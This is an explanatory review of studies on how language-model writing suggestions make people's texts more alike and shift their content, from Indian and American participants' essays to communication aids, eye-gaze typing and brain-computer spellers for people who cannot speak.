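| Time per task without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Time per task with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |

The difference in time saved could easily be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues still conclude that Americans benefited more, because they wrote more words per second for each suggestion they accepted. That measure is misleading because it divides a person's whole writing speed, including words they typed themselves, by the number of suggestions they accepted. If two people both write 24 words a minute, and one accepts two suggestions while the other accepts four, the first scores twice as high even if the suggestions saved neither of them any time.

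### How alike the texts became

To compare texts, Agarwal and colleagues used an OpenAI program that turns each one into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have a length of 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

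The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, a little under half a standard deviation. The significance test makes this result look more certain than it is, because it treats thousands of pairs of texts as separate observations although they come from only 118 people.

The researchers also trained a program to guess a writer's country from the embedding. It was right for 90.6% of texts written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the leave emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the leave emails written with suggestions, so the program could barely distinguish Indian from American writers. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because suggestions reduced grammatical errors by a similar amount in both groups.

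Texts also became more alike within each country, by about the same amount in both. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with similar results. In one, writing with a language model made argumentative essays less varied, and in another, ideas from a model made short stories better but more similar to one another.

The assistant brought Indian texts 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American ones, but brought American texts only 0.12 closer to unassisted Indian ones. The claim that writing moved towards Western styles rests on this difference. It fits a Western bias in the model, but Indian participants also took more of their text from the assistant, so they would probably have moved further even if its wording had been equally foreign to both groups. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this heavier use is part of the harm and shouldn't be adjusted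 for.

### Diwali without the goddess

One Indian participant who wrote without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family at Diwali and lighting the house with earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, mentioned lamps but not the goddess or any worship, and called Diwali a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", a phrase that could equally describe Christmas. Like the baseball captions, these texts are by two different people, so they only illustrate the change.

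The suggestions had less effect on what people chose to write about. Three of the 24 Indian participants without suggestions chose Christmas, compared with five of the 36 with them. Nobody without suggestions chose sushi and three people with them did, but these numbers are too small to conclude much from.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that 54% of Indian participants chose an Indian public figure without suggestions and 44% did with them. The 44% appears to be a counting error. It is 16 out of 36, but the published list of choices shows that 23 people chose 16 different Indian figures, with five choosing the actor Shah Rukh Khan. The correct share is therefore 64%, which is higher than without suggestions. Participants mostly wrote about whom they liked, regardless of which Western celebrity the assistant suggested first.

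### Why likely suggestions suit the majority

A language model learns from existing text which continuations are common, and an inline assistant usually shows only the most likely one. For example, if 40% of texts beginning "My favourite festival is" continue with Christmas, 20% with Thanksgiving and 5% with Diwali, the assistant will suggest Christmas first every time, even though most of the texts name something else.

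The assistant may suggest "Diwali" when a writer types "Di", but for the next few words it offers the most common description of Diwali, which may come largely from people explaining the festival to outsiders. A writer with something less common to say must type more, edit the suggestion, or accept it as it is.

The evidence that Indian participants corrected suggestions more often is weak. They changed an accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. Agarwal and colleagues call this difference significant, but they tested it on 100 random resamples of the same data, and almost any difference can look significant with enough resamples. The spread of their resamples implies a margin of error of roughly 12 points.

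Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) analyse this choice mathematically in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*. In their model, a person can accept the AI's default text, spend effort explaining what they want, or write alone, which takes a fixed amount of effort. People with typical preferences accept the default, and those with the most unusual preferences write alone. People somewhere in between end up with the text furthest from what they wanted.

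A simplified version, which leaves out explaining and editing, shows why. Three people need to send an email that would take five minutes to write. Ana would spend up to one minute to avoid the assistant's wording, Bela up to four and Chitra up to ten. Ana and Bela accept the assistant's draft because writing their own would take more time than it is worth to them. Chitra writes her own, so her email sounds like her, and Bela loses the most. If the email took twenty minutes to write, Chitra would accept the draft too, and would lose more than Bela. Castro and colleagues therefore expect homogenisation to be a particular risk in tasks that take a lot of time or effort without AI.

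Advice from newer models still leans towards Western views. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put personal dilemmas, such as one about arranged marriage, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For users from India, the advice was 0.82 points more individualist, on a five-point scale, than survey data on Indian values would predict. For Japanese users, it was more group-minded than surveys would predict. Advice can therefore also be a poor fit because it exaggerates how much people differ from the majority.

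In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) gave office workers whole drafts, and the workers mostly conformed to them. The 86 Japanese and 89 American participants each wrote three emails to a boss in their own language: one alone, one with a direct draft and one with an indirect, apologetic draft. The researchers counted markers such as apologies and polite request forms. Japanese participants' emails changed by 3.70 markers per 100 words with the direct draft and 0.23 with the indirect one. Americans' emails changed by 0.53 with the direct draft and 4.90 with the indirect one.

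Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. But on average at least 87% of the words in the finished emails came from the draft, so people who started further from its style had to move further to end up near it. The researchers also picked the drafts for maximum contrast, so an ordinary assistant would probably cause smaller shifts. All three models they used wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese, but when an Indian writes in English, the language of the prompt doesn't indicate the writer's culture.

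### Writing in a second language

The Indian participants may have accepted more suggestions because of language rather than culture. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (2021), Buschek, Zürn and Eiband had 156 people write four emails each, with zero, one, three or six phrases suggested at a time. The suggestions came from GPT-2, which the researchers had trained further on the Enron emails. About 40% of the participants were native English speakers, and many of the others lived in Poland, Portugal or Italy. When suggestions were available, non-native speakers took about 21 words per email from them and native speakers about 14, in emails that averaged 46 words.

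Non-native writers were also more likely to report using words they would not have used on their own, and they felt less like the author, although most people in both groups still felt they were the author. People took longer on average to write an email when offered six phrases (247 seconds) than when offered one (188) or none (196).

The suggestions seem to have replaced some phrases with others. Phrases such as "have a lovely day" were 14 times as common in birthday emails written without suggestions, while parts of "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common with them. In another task, people played a recruiter confirming an interview with someone they had just spoken to on the phone. Phrases that mentioned the earlier contact were 10 to 12 times as common without suggestions, so some emails may have lost a fact as well as a personal touch. Buschek and colleagues found these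 examples by ranking phrases according to how much their frequency differed with and without suggestions, which picks out the most extreme cases, including any that arose by chance.

### Hesitant and self-assured suggestions

An assistant's style can also differ from the writer's. In *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication* (Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2023), 738 adults in the United States wrote to a manager asking for a promotion. Some wrote alone, and others received GPT-4 suggestions in either a hesitant or a self-assured style.

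People with the self-assured assistant took 55% of their text from it, compared with 45% for those with the hesitant one, but they felt less in control. Among men, 60% of those with the self-assured assistant felt a lot or a great deal of control over the final message, compared with 73% of those with the hesitant one. Among women and non-binary participants, the figures were 71% and 80%. People with the self-assured assistant were also less likely to feel that the message was theirs, possibly because the confident style didn't sound like them or because they had written less of the message.

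Men and women reacted similarly to self-assured suggestions, although Kadoma and colleagues had expected these to suit men better because earlier research associates assertive language with men. The style also did not affect whether people felt that the assistant was made for people like them or sounded like them. People who felt this way kept more of their sense of control and ownership when they relied heavily on the assistant. That finding comes from an exploratory analysis of answers people gave after writing, so feeling in control may have led them to think the assistant suited them.

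### Personalised suggestions and other remedies

If suggestions pull people towards the majority, an assistant that imitates the writer might pull less. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) asked half of their 176 participants for a writing sample. GPT-4o summarised each sample's style in five characteristics, such as tone and formality, and used them to shape its suggestions for a proposal and a cover letter. Personalisation raised people's sense of ownership by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, less than half of the gap between these texts and an email people had written without AI.

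People with personalised suggestions also took about five percentage points more of their text from the assistant. The main results don't include how similar different writers' texts were, so they can't show that personalisation reduced homogenisation, and the examples don't suggest that it did. One ordinary suggestion was "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset", while a personalised one was "I thrive in dynamic environments where innovation meets impact". The second may match one applicant's formal style, but thousands of applicants could send either.

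Personalisation of this kind could even increase content shift, because people accept more of the suggested text and are more comfortable with it. A summary of someone's tone also doesn't include how their family celebrates Diwali. A model trained on a person's own messages, as some communication aids use, would have more of this personal detail to draw on.

Another approach is to steer the model away from its usual phrases. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) reports that one such technique made a model's outputs 85% to 167% more varied in meaning, and that 16 regular AI users rated the results as more useful and coherent. But an unusual phrase may be no closer to what the writer would have said.

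People can also be prompted to rely less on the assistant. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) adapted the Indian and American experiment for 149 new participants and again found that Indians relied more on suggestions. Before writing, some participants saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to survey questions about topics such as trust and religion. On average, seeing the AI's values reduced the share of text people took from it by 20%. Most of the suggestions were unrelated to those values, so the chart may have worked mainly by reminding people that the AI's voice was not their own. Warnings failed in the attitude experiments, but they were meant to protect people's opinions, which is harder than reducing their use of the text.

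The best evidence that homogenisation depends on circumstances comes from *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026). In two preregistered experiments, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half could use a chatbot however they liked. The researchers also offered people bonuses for either originality or technical quality, chosen at random.

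The chatbot's full drafts were very similar, and many stories began with "I woke up". People rarely submitted them unchanged, and their edits and further requests restored much of the variety. Bonuses for originality increased variety further, but the effect was statistically significant only for the sales pitches. On most measures, texts written with AI were still more alike than texts written without it. People with more experience of AI relied on it more, and their texts were more alike.

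## Communication aids for people who cannot speak

The writers in the experiments described so far could reject a suggestion and type their own words within seconds. This usually takes much longer for people who use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC). *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical rate of 12 to 18 words a minute for AAC users, compared with 125 to 185 for people who speak. A ten-word sentence takes 40 seconds at 15 words a minute, compared with 4 seconds at 150.

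### How AAC users compose messages

Weinberg and his co-authors interviewed seven AAC users. Four selected letters or symbols by touch, and three mainly did so by looking at a key until the device registered it. The device then speaks the message in a synthetic voice, though some people prefer to show the screen. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) reports that people typing by eye gaze usually write fewer than 10 words a minute. One man in the study averaged about 4 words a minute on his ordinary keyboard, so ten words took him around two and a half minutes.

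Five of the seven interviewees also stored phrases in advance, such as "I am sorry about that". A stored phrase comes out quickly, but it can't refer to anything the other person has just said.

An AAC user might need 40 seconds for ten words, and a speaking person can say a hundred in that time. If the conversation has moved on by then, a joke about the earlier subject causes confusion. One interviewee described noticing something funny while halfway through typing something else, and having no way to say it without giving up the first message.

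AAC users also find it harder to listen and to show that they are listening. Weinberg, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) studied the nods and murmurs that show a speaker someone is paying attention, working with four AAC users and four speech-language pathologists for *One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'*. AAC users have to look at the device to compose a message, so they miss the other person's expressions, and that person may think they have stopped listening. Stopping to type "yeah" interrupts the longer message. The study gathered observations and opinions, and didn't compare messages written with and without suggestions.

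Slowness also changes what people say. One of the seven interviewees said that sometimes "you have to sacrifice what you would want to say" because it is too long. This complicates the idea of content shift, because her message without suggestions may already be a shortened version of what she meant. A suggestion could change that message a great deal and still bring it closer to her intention.

Researchers define conversational agency as a person's capacity to express and achieve their goals in conversation. It depends on timing as well as wording. A person has little agency if they finish a well-worded objection after the group has voted, or if their device promptly says something they don't believe. Stephanie Valencia, who studies AAC at the University of Maryland, told Robinson for *The AI That Tells a Joke With You* (2025) that AI also raises the question of whether users like the style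 of a suggestion that helps them reach their goal.

### One word in, a sentence out

In *The less I type, the better*, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) had 12 AAC users try three tools that turned very short inputs into full phrases. One extended a short reply, one answered questions about the user from background information, and one turned a word into a request for help. With the third, someone might enter "window" and choose from several polite ways of asking a visitor to open it.

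Participants thought the tools could save them time and physical and mental effort. They also wanted the phrases to reflect their own way of communicating, but the University of Maryland College of Information reports that some phrases were too formal for the situation and that the tools could reduce how much personality users expressed. AAC users "really take pride in the authorship of their words", Valencia said.

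These findings are about perceptions and don't show how far the generated phrases differed from what the 12 people would have typed themselves. A change in wording may matter little when the user asks someone to open a window, since an overly formal request still works. It matters more in answers to questions about the user's life, where the model can also get facts wrong.

Users also have to consider how listeners will judge them. Weinberg and his co-authors cite earlier research in which AAC users worried that people would take AI-generated text as a sign that they lacked ability or couldn't be bothered. *Let's look before we leap*, from the AAC app maker AssistiveWare, also mentions users' concern about "undue judgment regarding authorship". People have questioned authorship in this field before because of facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the typist's hand or arm.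 In the chat experiments with smart replies, people who suspected their partner of using them rated that partner as less friendly, though their guesses were mostly poor. An AAC user says nearly everything through a device, so a suspicious listener could doubt any of it.

### Jokes that arrive in time

Jokes are a hard test for a communication aid because they depend on timing and personality. After the interviews, Weinberg and colleagues built four versions of an app that listened to a conversation and used a language model to suggest funny remarks. Five of the interviewees tried them in role-played conversations with a researcher, on subjects such as ordering a pizza.

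The versions differed in how much the user contributed. In Context Bubble Selection, users could pick the parts of the conversation they wanted to joke about. Two others worked from keywords. The Full-auto version simply displayed a joke, which the user could speak, edit or replace with another.

The researchers have thin evidence for their conclusion that AAC users are willing to give up some control when timing is critical. Only four people tried Full-auto. One of them typed every comment himself, probably because his eye-gaze keyboard covered the suggestions. Another asked for a new joke at least 24 times, used three after editing them, and otherwise typed their own. The remaining two liked Full-auto for its simplicity. Participants also gave Context Bubble Selection the best ratings for both timing and matching what they meant, so they didn't clearly have to choose between speed and control.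 In the earlier interviews, four of the seven had said that expressiveness mattered more than timing in a joke.

Still, giving up control can mean letting the app supply an opinion. When the researcher asked a participant what she thought of pineapple on pizza, she let Full-auto answer. It compared the combination to "a funky dance party in your mouth" and called it strangely delicious. The app had no information about whether she liked pineapple. She may have agreed, or she may have cared more about getting a laugh while the question was fresh. When asked later how well the AI had matched her intentions, she replied, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it."

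Weinberg told Robinson that such a remark is meant to keep the conversation flowing, and that "it is not so much about the joke itself". If so, a joke that misstates someone's taste in pizza may still achieve what they wanted. The error would matter more if a friend remembered the answer and ordered accordingly.

The study measured ratings and recorded how people used each version, but it didn't measure content shift.

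### Typing only the first letters

In Google's SpeakFaster, the system that Cai and colleagues tested, the user types the first letter of every word, so "I saw him play in the bedroom" becomes "ishpitb". A language model then suggests five phrases that fit both the letters and the conversation so far. If the right phrase isn't there, the user can spell out part of a word, such as "bedr". If only one word is wrong, as in "I saw him play in the backyard", the user can select "backyard" and see other words beginning with B. As a last resort, the user can type the whole message.

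Initials leave the model much less to decide than an open prompt does. Because each phrase has only one set of initials, its probability splits into two parts:

P(phrase | conversation) = P(initials | conversation) × P(phrase | conversation, initials)

When the user types the initials of a phrase, the model only has to predict the rest. Suppose the intended phrase has 20 bits of surprisal, given the conversation. If its initials account for 17 bits, 3 remain, so the phrase has a probability of 1/8 among those that fit the initials and a good chance of appearing in a list of five. If the user instead enters a keyword that accounts for 8 bits, 12 remain, and the probability is 1/4,096. If the user just presses a button, without entering any text, all 20 bits remain, and the probability is about one in a million. The model will produce a fluent sentence in each case, but the less information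 the user supplies, the more likely that sentence is to differ from the one the user had in mind.

| What the user enters | Some messages that still fit |
|---|---|
| The initials "ili" | I loved it. I liked it. I loathed it. |
| The keyword "film" | I loved the film. The film was too long. Shall we see a film? |
| Nothing | Anything that suits the conversation |

Initials also fix the number and order of the words, so the model can't add a compliment or a second sentence. Keyword systems give the model more freedom. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) describes one called *KWickChat*, which builds a whole sentence from a few keywords, some details about the user and what the other person has said.

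Initials don't rule out every serious mistake. They distinguish "I loved it" from "I hated it", but not from "I loathed it". SpeakFaster also shortens a contraction to a single letter, so "I can come" and "I can't come" both become "icc". The user can see the difference in the list if they read it carefully.

Two men with motor neurone disease who typed by eye gaze tested the system. The table gives their average speeds in words a minute.

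| | Ordinary eye-gaze keyboard | SpeakFaster |
|---|---|---|
| First man, copying given sentences | 4.05 | 6.54 |
| First man, writing his own replies | 4.37 | 6.38 |
| Second man, writing his own replies | 8.1 | 10.4 |

The gain in the second row could be due to chance. In the third row, the ordinary speed comes from six months of the man's conversations with relatives and caregivers, while the SpeakFaster speed comes from 27 phrases in test conversations with a researcher. The two kinds of conversation may have differed in ways that affected his speed.

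SpeakFaster did not speed up typing overall for 19 people without disabilities who used a touchscreen. On average, they were about 13% faster when copying and 10% slower when writing their own replies. The first man gained more because each keystroke took him about 3.5 to 5 seconds, so avoiding several of them saved more time than the nearly 13 seconds he spent choosing a phrase when copying. Choosing a phrase took him about 21 seconds when he wrote his own replies. Cai and colleagues suggest that the method could also help people who type with a switch or through brain signals.

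The study measured speed, keystrokes and, in the copy task, errors, but it did not measure content shift. When participants wrote their own replies, the researchers had no record of what they had meant to say, so an accepted suggestion that was close but wrong would have looked like a success. Replacing "backyard" with "bedroom" takes several more selections, and a tired user with someone waiting might leave "backyard" in. Researchers could check for this by asking users after each conversation whether every phrase was what they meant.

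### A model trained on one man's messages

Tobias Weinberg, who led the study of jokes, lost his ability to speak as a teenager. He usually types on his phone and shows people the screen. He was both the lead author and the only participant of *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026), in which he used an app trained on his own messages. He types about 31 words a minute on a full keyboard, much faster than most AAC users.

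He first recorded everything he typed in face-to-face conversations for seven months, which came to 19,764 messages averaging 8.5 words. The team removed messages he didn't want to disclose and others that a filter flagged as offensive, then used the rest to train a version of GPT-4.1-mini. For the next three months, the app showed suggestions in grey after the cursor, and he could accept as many words of each as he wanted.

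The project changed what he said before the app made any suggestions. Because he knew the app was storing his words, he cut down on swearing, gossip and dark humour, even with close friends. "I don't want the LLM to learn this from me," he remembers thinking. When he needed to complain about a neighbour, he went back to his old notes app. The model therefore learned from language that was politer than his usual speech, and the filtering made it more polite still.

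Weinberg accepted suggested text in only 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3%. The suggestions added an average of 7.5 words to each of these messages, about 1,150 words in all. If his messages were as long as before, that is roughly 2% of what he said. His use varied a lot with the situation. He accepted 74 words during one meeting about his research, but rejected all 130 suggestions he received while rushing through an airport.

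His diary contains a clear example of a suggestion adding content. He was describing another researcher's study when the app offered "and later analyzed the themes in the responses." This was accurate, and he accepted it although he hadn't initially intended to say it, much as the hosts mentioned more of their hobbies when an assistant suggested them. He also noticed the suggestions pulling conversations towards familiar subjects and vocabulary.

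In other ways, the model kept details that a general assistant might have lost. It offered Argentine slang and switched between Spanish and English mid-sentence, as he does. When a colleague didn't know what a knish was, it supplied "a Jewish food that's basically a pastry filled with stuff like potatoes". The assistant that described Diwali as a time for family gatherings also explained a tradition in general terms, but here he needed a general explanation in his own casual style. At other times, the app brought up his religious background when he was introducing himself to an academic or chatting about the weekend.

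His habit of showing people his screen caused another problem. He rarely accepted the suggestions, but people could still read them and sometimes took them for his own words. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

He averaged 41.7 words a minute in messages with accepted suggestions and 31.4 in the others. Speeds varied so much that the average for those 153 messages has a margin of error of about 11 words a minute, so the difference could be due to chance. He also chose when to accept suggestions, often when explaining his research, a subject he may type about faster anyway.

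The study measured how much he used the suggestions, how fast he typed and how he felt about it. It didn't compare the content of his messages with and without suggestions, but a similar project easily could. The app had a button for turning suggestions off, so researchers could turn them off on randomly chosen days and compare the topics, slang and length of the user's messages with those from other days. The result would apply to only one person, but the system is built to imitate that person's messages.

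### The sound of the voice and the choice of words

Listeners also judge AAC users by how the device sounds. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 AAC users about their synthetic voices and interviewed six. Three quarters of respondents said it was important that their voice reflected their cultural identity, and 57% rated it as difficult to personalise. Respondents born outside the United States were less satisfied with the available voices than those born there (2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.6). One interviewee, a 36-year-old Black man, said, "For 31 years, I never heard a voice synthesizer sound like me."

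A synthetic voice that doesn't suit someone can still become part of their identity. An Argentine interviewee had spoken for years through "Rodrigo", a Mexican Spanish voice. When he sent friends clips of a new Argentine voice, they replied that it wasn't him. Similarly, if an assistant supplied enough of a person's phrases for long enough, friends might come to recognise those phrases as that person's own. But this study concerned the sound of the voice and measured perceptions, so it doesn't show whether that happens.

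Researchers should also be careful with reports that AI output suits someone. In one interview, a woman agreed that the generated voices fitted her identity, but later admitted, "I had to give you something." Participants may sometimes approve a suggested phrase for the same reason.

Word choice matters more when people can't control their tone of voice. A person who speaks can use tone to make a bland phrase sarcastic or affectionate. Several AAC users in the study of jokes said their devices couldn't do this, and one said his jokes could come out sounding angry. When a suggestion replaces a distinctive phrase with a standard one, these users have fewer other ways to express their personality.

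Weinberg and his co-authors explain their concern about wording by citing *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, which tested whether AI can correct a text without changing its meaning. The study used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, along with experts' feedback and the students' own revisions. The researchers gave the essays and the feedback to three language models, with instructions ranging from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar.

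Even when asked for minimal or grammatical edits, the models changed the essays substantially and tended to move them in the same direction. One student had argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the opposite and no longer supports the conclusion. Minimal edits also removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns, making the essays less personal.

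This study did measure content, but not in AAC users. It also relied partly on embeddings, which reflect style as well as meaning, so a large shift in them doesn't prove that an essay's argument changed. The example about perks and drawbacks is more convincing because readers can compare the two sentences themselves.

An aid that turns typed fragments into polished sentences would do a similar job to the models in this test, but with less text to work from. "Not ready go" could mean that the user isn't ready to leave, or that the user isn't ready and the others should go ahead. The students' essays gave the models the rest of the argument as context, and a student could take time to compare a revision with the original. An AAC user who has spent 40 seconds typing three words while someone waits for an answer has good reason to press the speak button after a quick glance at the sentence.

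## Brain-computer spellers that use language models

An eye-gaze keyboard works only for people who can aim their eyes reliably. A BCI speller needs no movement because it uses brain activity to identify the letter the user is attending to. The best-known type is the P300 speller, which Farwell and Donchin introduced in 1988. People usually look at the letter they want, but they can also attend to it without looking straight at it (Mora-Cortes, Manyakov and colleagues, 2014, *Language Model Applications to Spelling with Brain-Computer Interfaces*).

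P300 spellers are very slow. In 2000, Donchin and colleagues proposed speeding them up by correcting spelling and using regularities of English, such as which letters tend to follow which. Language models can now do both, and some can write the whole message.

### From a flash to a letter

A P300 speller makes one selection as follows:

1. The screen shows a grid of letters, typically six rows by six columns. The user wears a cap of electrodes that records electrical activity at the scalp (an electroencephalogram, or EEG) and concentrates on one letter, such as K.
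2. Rows and columns light up one at a time in random order, about five or six a second.
3. Most flashes miss K. When K's row or column lights up, the brain reacts to the rare event the user was waiting for, and the voltage rises slightly about 300 milliseconds later. This rise is the P300 (the P stands for positive).
4. A program trained on earlier recordings scores each flash by how much the activity after it looks like a P300.
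5. The whole grid flashes several more times. The program adds up the scores for each row and column, then types the letter where the highest-scoring row and column cross.

The program needs several rounds because the brain's other activity hides a single P300. Over eight rounds, the P300s add up to eight times the size of one. The other activity is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so it partly cancels out and its total grows only about 2.8 times (the square root of 8). The P300 therefore stands out about 2.8 times as clearly as in a single round.

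Hong, Wang and Najafizadeh (2024), in *ChatBCI*, used eight rounds on a grid of five rows and eight columns. Each round has 13 flashes, one every 0.14 seconds, and a one-second pause. Another two seconds pass after each selection:

time per selection = 8 × (13 × 0.14 + 1) + 2 ≈ 24.6 seconds

Mistakes make spelling slower still, because the user has to select a delete key, which can also go wrong. When Hong and colleagues' seven volunteers spelled letter by letter, 78% of their selections were correct. Each selection therefore added a net 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56 characters on average, so a 26-character sentence should take about 46 selections. The volunteers averaged 44, which took them nearly 28 minutes. One spent 40 minutes on "I want to go to the restroom" and didn't finish it.

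### Three jobs for a language model

A language model can help a speller in three ways. It can weight the decoder, the program that turns brain signals into letters, so that likely letters need less evidence. It can offer completions, which appear as extra keys that the user selects like letters. Or it can draft a whole message from a few words.

Users can refuse completions and drafts, just as they can refuse suggestions on phones and in email. When a language model is used to weight the decoder, it can change which letter appears without showing the user a suggestion to accept or refuse.

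### When the model outvotes the brain signal

The weighting relies on a language-model prior, the probability that the decoder gives to a letter before it looks at the brain signal. The decoder multiplies this prior by how well the signal fits the letter:

P(letter | text so far, signal) ∝ P(letter | text so far) × P(signal | letter)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To compare two letters, we only need the ratio of their results.

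Suppose a woman has spelled "I feel ti" and wants to write "tipsy". The model gives P a prior of 0.01 and R, which would lead to "tired", a prior of 0.60. She concentrates on P, and the signal fits P 20 times as well as it fits R. The decoder calculates:

odds of R over P = (0.60 ÷ 0.01) × (1 ÷ 20) = 3

R wins 3 to 1, although the signal clearly favoured P. The result depends on how strong the signal is.

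| Signal favours P by | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | R wins 12 to 1 |
| 20 to 1 | R wins 3 to 1 |
| 60 to 1 | A tie |
| 100 to 1 | P wins 5 to 3 |

The decoder's choice of R at 20 to 1 is reasonable. If the priors suit this woman, she meant R in three out of four cases with a signal like this. The prior therefore reduces the total number of errors, but the errors it causes affect people who are saying something unusual. An inline assistant that always suggests the most common continuation has a similar bias, except that its users can ignore the suggestions.

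She can see the R and delete it, but the speller will start her next attempt from the same prior. More flashes would help. If eight rounds produce evidence favoring P by 20 to 1 and further rounds are equally informative, P becomes as probable as R after about 11 rounds and nearly 7 times as probable after 16. Some spellers keep flashing until one letter is probable enough, so they select likely letters quickly and take longer over unlikely ones, but they can still stop too early and select the likely letter when the user wants another.

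The table also shows that people with weaker brain signals get more of their text from the model. At 5 to 1, the text depends almost entirely on the prior. Someone whose signals are hard to read because of illness or fatigue may therefore benefit most from a prior and also have the most trouble overruling it.

Real priors can be much stronger than 60 to 1. In *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, a model given "yeste" assigns R a probability of 0.9999. The signal would have to favour any other letter over R by at least 9,999 to 1 for the speller to choose it. This prior would rarely do harm, because almost everyone who types "yeste" wants "yesterday". But a rare surname could be nearly impossible to spell without a way to switch the prior off.

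### Correcting the text afterwards

A language model can also correct the text after the decoder has finished. Lebedev and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting a P300 speller to a large language model*, simulated this with existing recordings and did not test the system live. They generated text with the kinds of spelling errors that P300 spellers make and had a model correct it. The corrections were better when the model was given the full sentence. They suggest that people could spell faster if each letter no longer had to be so accurate.

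Mora-Cortes and colleagues report that most P300 errors put the letter in the wrong row or the wrong column, which makes some confusions much more likely than others. If the alphabet is laid out in rows of six, H, N and T are in the same column, so a user trying to spell "I am hot" could produce "I am tot". A model correcting this could choose "hot" or "not", since each is a single row error away from "tot". If a nurse has just asked "Are you comfortable?", both "I am hot" and "I am not" make sense as replies. If the speller had typed "I am not" instead of "I am tot", the model would have had nothing to correct.

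Researchers can count such mistakes in a simulation because they know what the text should say. In a conversation only the user knows, and a fluent wrong sentence is harder for everyone else to notice than a spelling error like "I am tot", which at least shows that something went wrong.

*Towards Predictive Communication*, a 2025 review of language models in BCIs, recommends letting the model look things up in external sources so that it makes fewer false statements. This could help with a train time or a drug name, but it wouldn't help the model choose between "hot" and "not", because no outside source records how the user feels.

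### Implants that decode speech

Speech BCIs use implanted electrodes to detect a person's attempts to speak and turn them into text or a synthetic voice. In *From Neurons to Conversation*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) report that the best results generally come from combining decoded speech sounds or similar small units with a language model. They also warn that strong language models can hide decoding errors by producing plausible text.

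One early system in their review had a vocabulary of 50 words. It identified 47.1% of individual words correctly. When a language model helped decode full sentences, the median word error rate was 25.6%. These figures come from different analyses, so the language model may not account for the whole difference.

Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, acknowledge that a language model could shift a message towards statistical trends in other people's writing. But they argue that without one, the output would usually be further from what the user meant, so limiting the model wouldn't necessarily give the user more control. This is a strong argument while decoders make so many mistakes, but it is about averages. A model that improves most sentences can still make worse the few to which it assigns low probability,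 so researchers should report accuracy on improbable sentences separately.

Casey Harrell, who has motor neurone disease, has used a speech implant from the University of California, Davis since 2023. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes two years of independent daily use. The 99% comes from controlled tests. In daily use, Harrell judged the system accurate 92% of the time, according to The Register's *AI and brain-computer interface allow speechless ALS patient to work full-time*. The lower figure is more relevant here because he was choosing what to say and only he knew what he meant. But he may have counted some sentences as accurate when they were slightly off.

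### Completions on a brain-controlled keyboard

ChatBCI's keyboard shows ten words suggested by GPT-3.5 on either side of the letters. The words flash along with the rest of the keyboard, and the user selects one by concentrating on it. Seven volunteers without disabilities each chose a picture of an apple, water, a restroom or a phone and made up a sentence about it. They then copied the sentence, first with suggestions and then without them.

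Suggestions cut the average time from 27.6 to 10.4 minutes, though one volunteer was slower with them. They saved 53% of the selections that flawless letter-by-letter spelling would need. Everyone did the version without suggestions second, so tiredness may have made that version look worse.

In the second task, the volunteers had to improvise a sentence starting with H, using suggested words as much as possible. They saved 81% of keystrokes and reached 8.5 characters a minute. One wrote "Hope is never lost", and another produced a string of words that began "Home decor magazine subscription trends design ideas".

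The volunteers in this task had no intention to convey apart from finishing a sentence. In real communication, different wording is fine as long as it conveys the same intention, and Hong and colleagues consider this task closer to that. But the 81% saving shows how little effort people need to produce text when they don't mind what it says, so someone who wants to tell a nurse where it hurts can't expect to save as much.

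In this experiment, content also shifted in an unusual way, through mistaken selections. The volunteers reported that five of their 76 selections were not what they had intended. They were allowed to leave mistakes in, and the published counts suggest that they left all five in. Four of the seven sentences therefore seem to include an unintended selection, after which the writer carried on.

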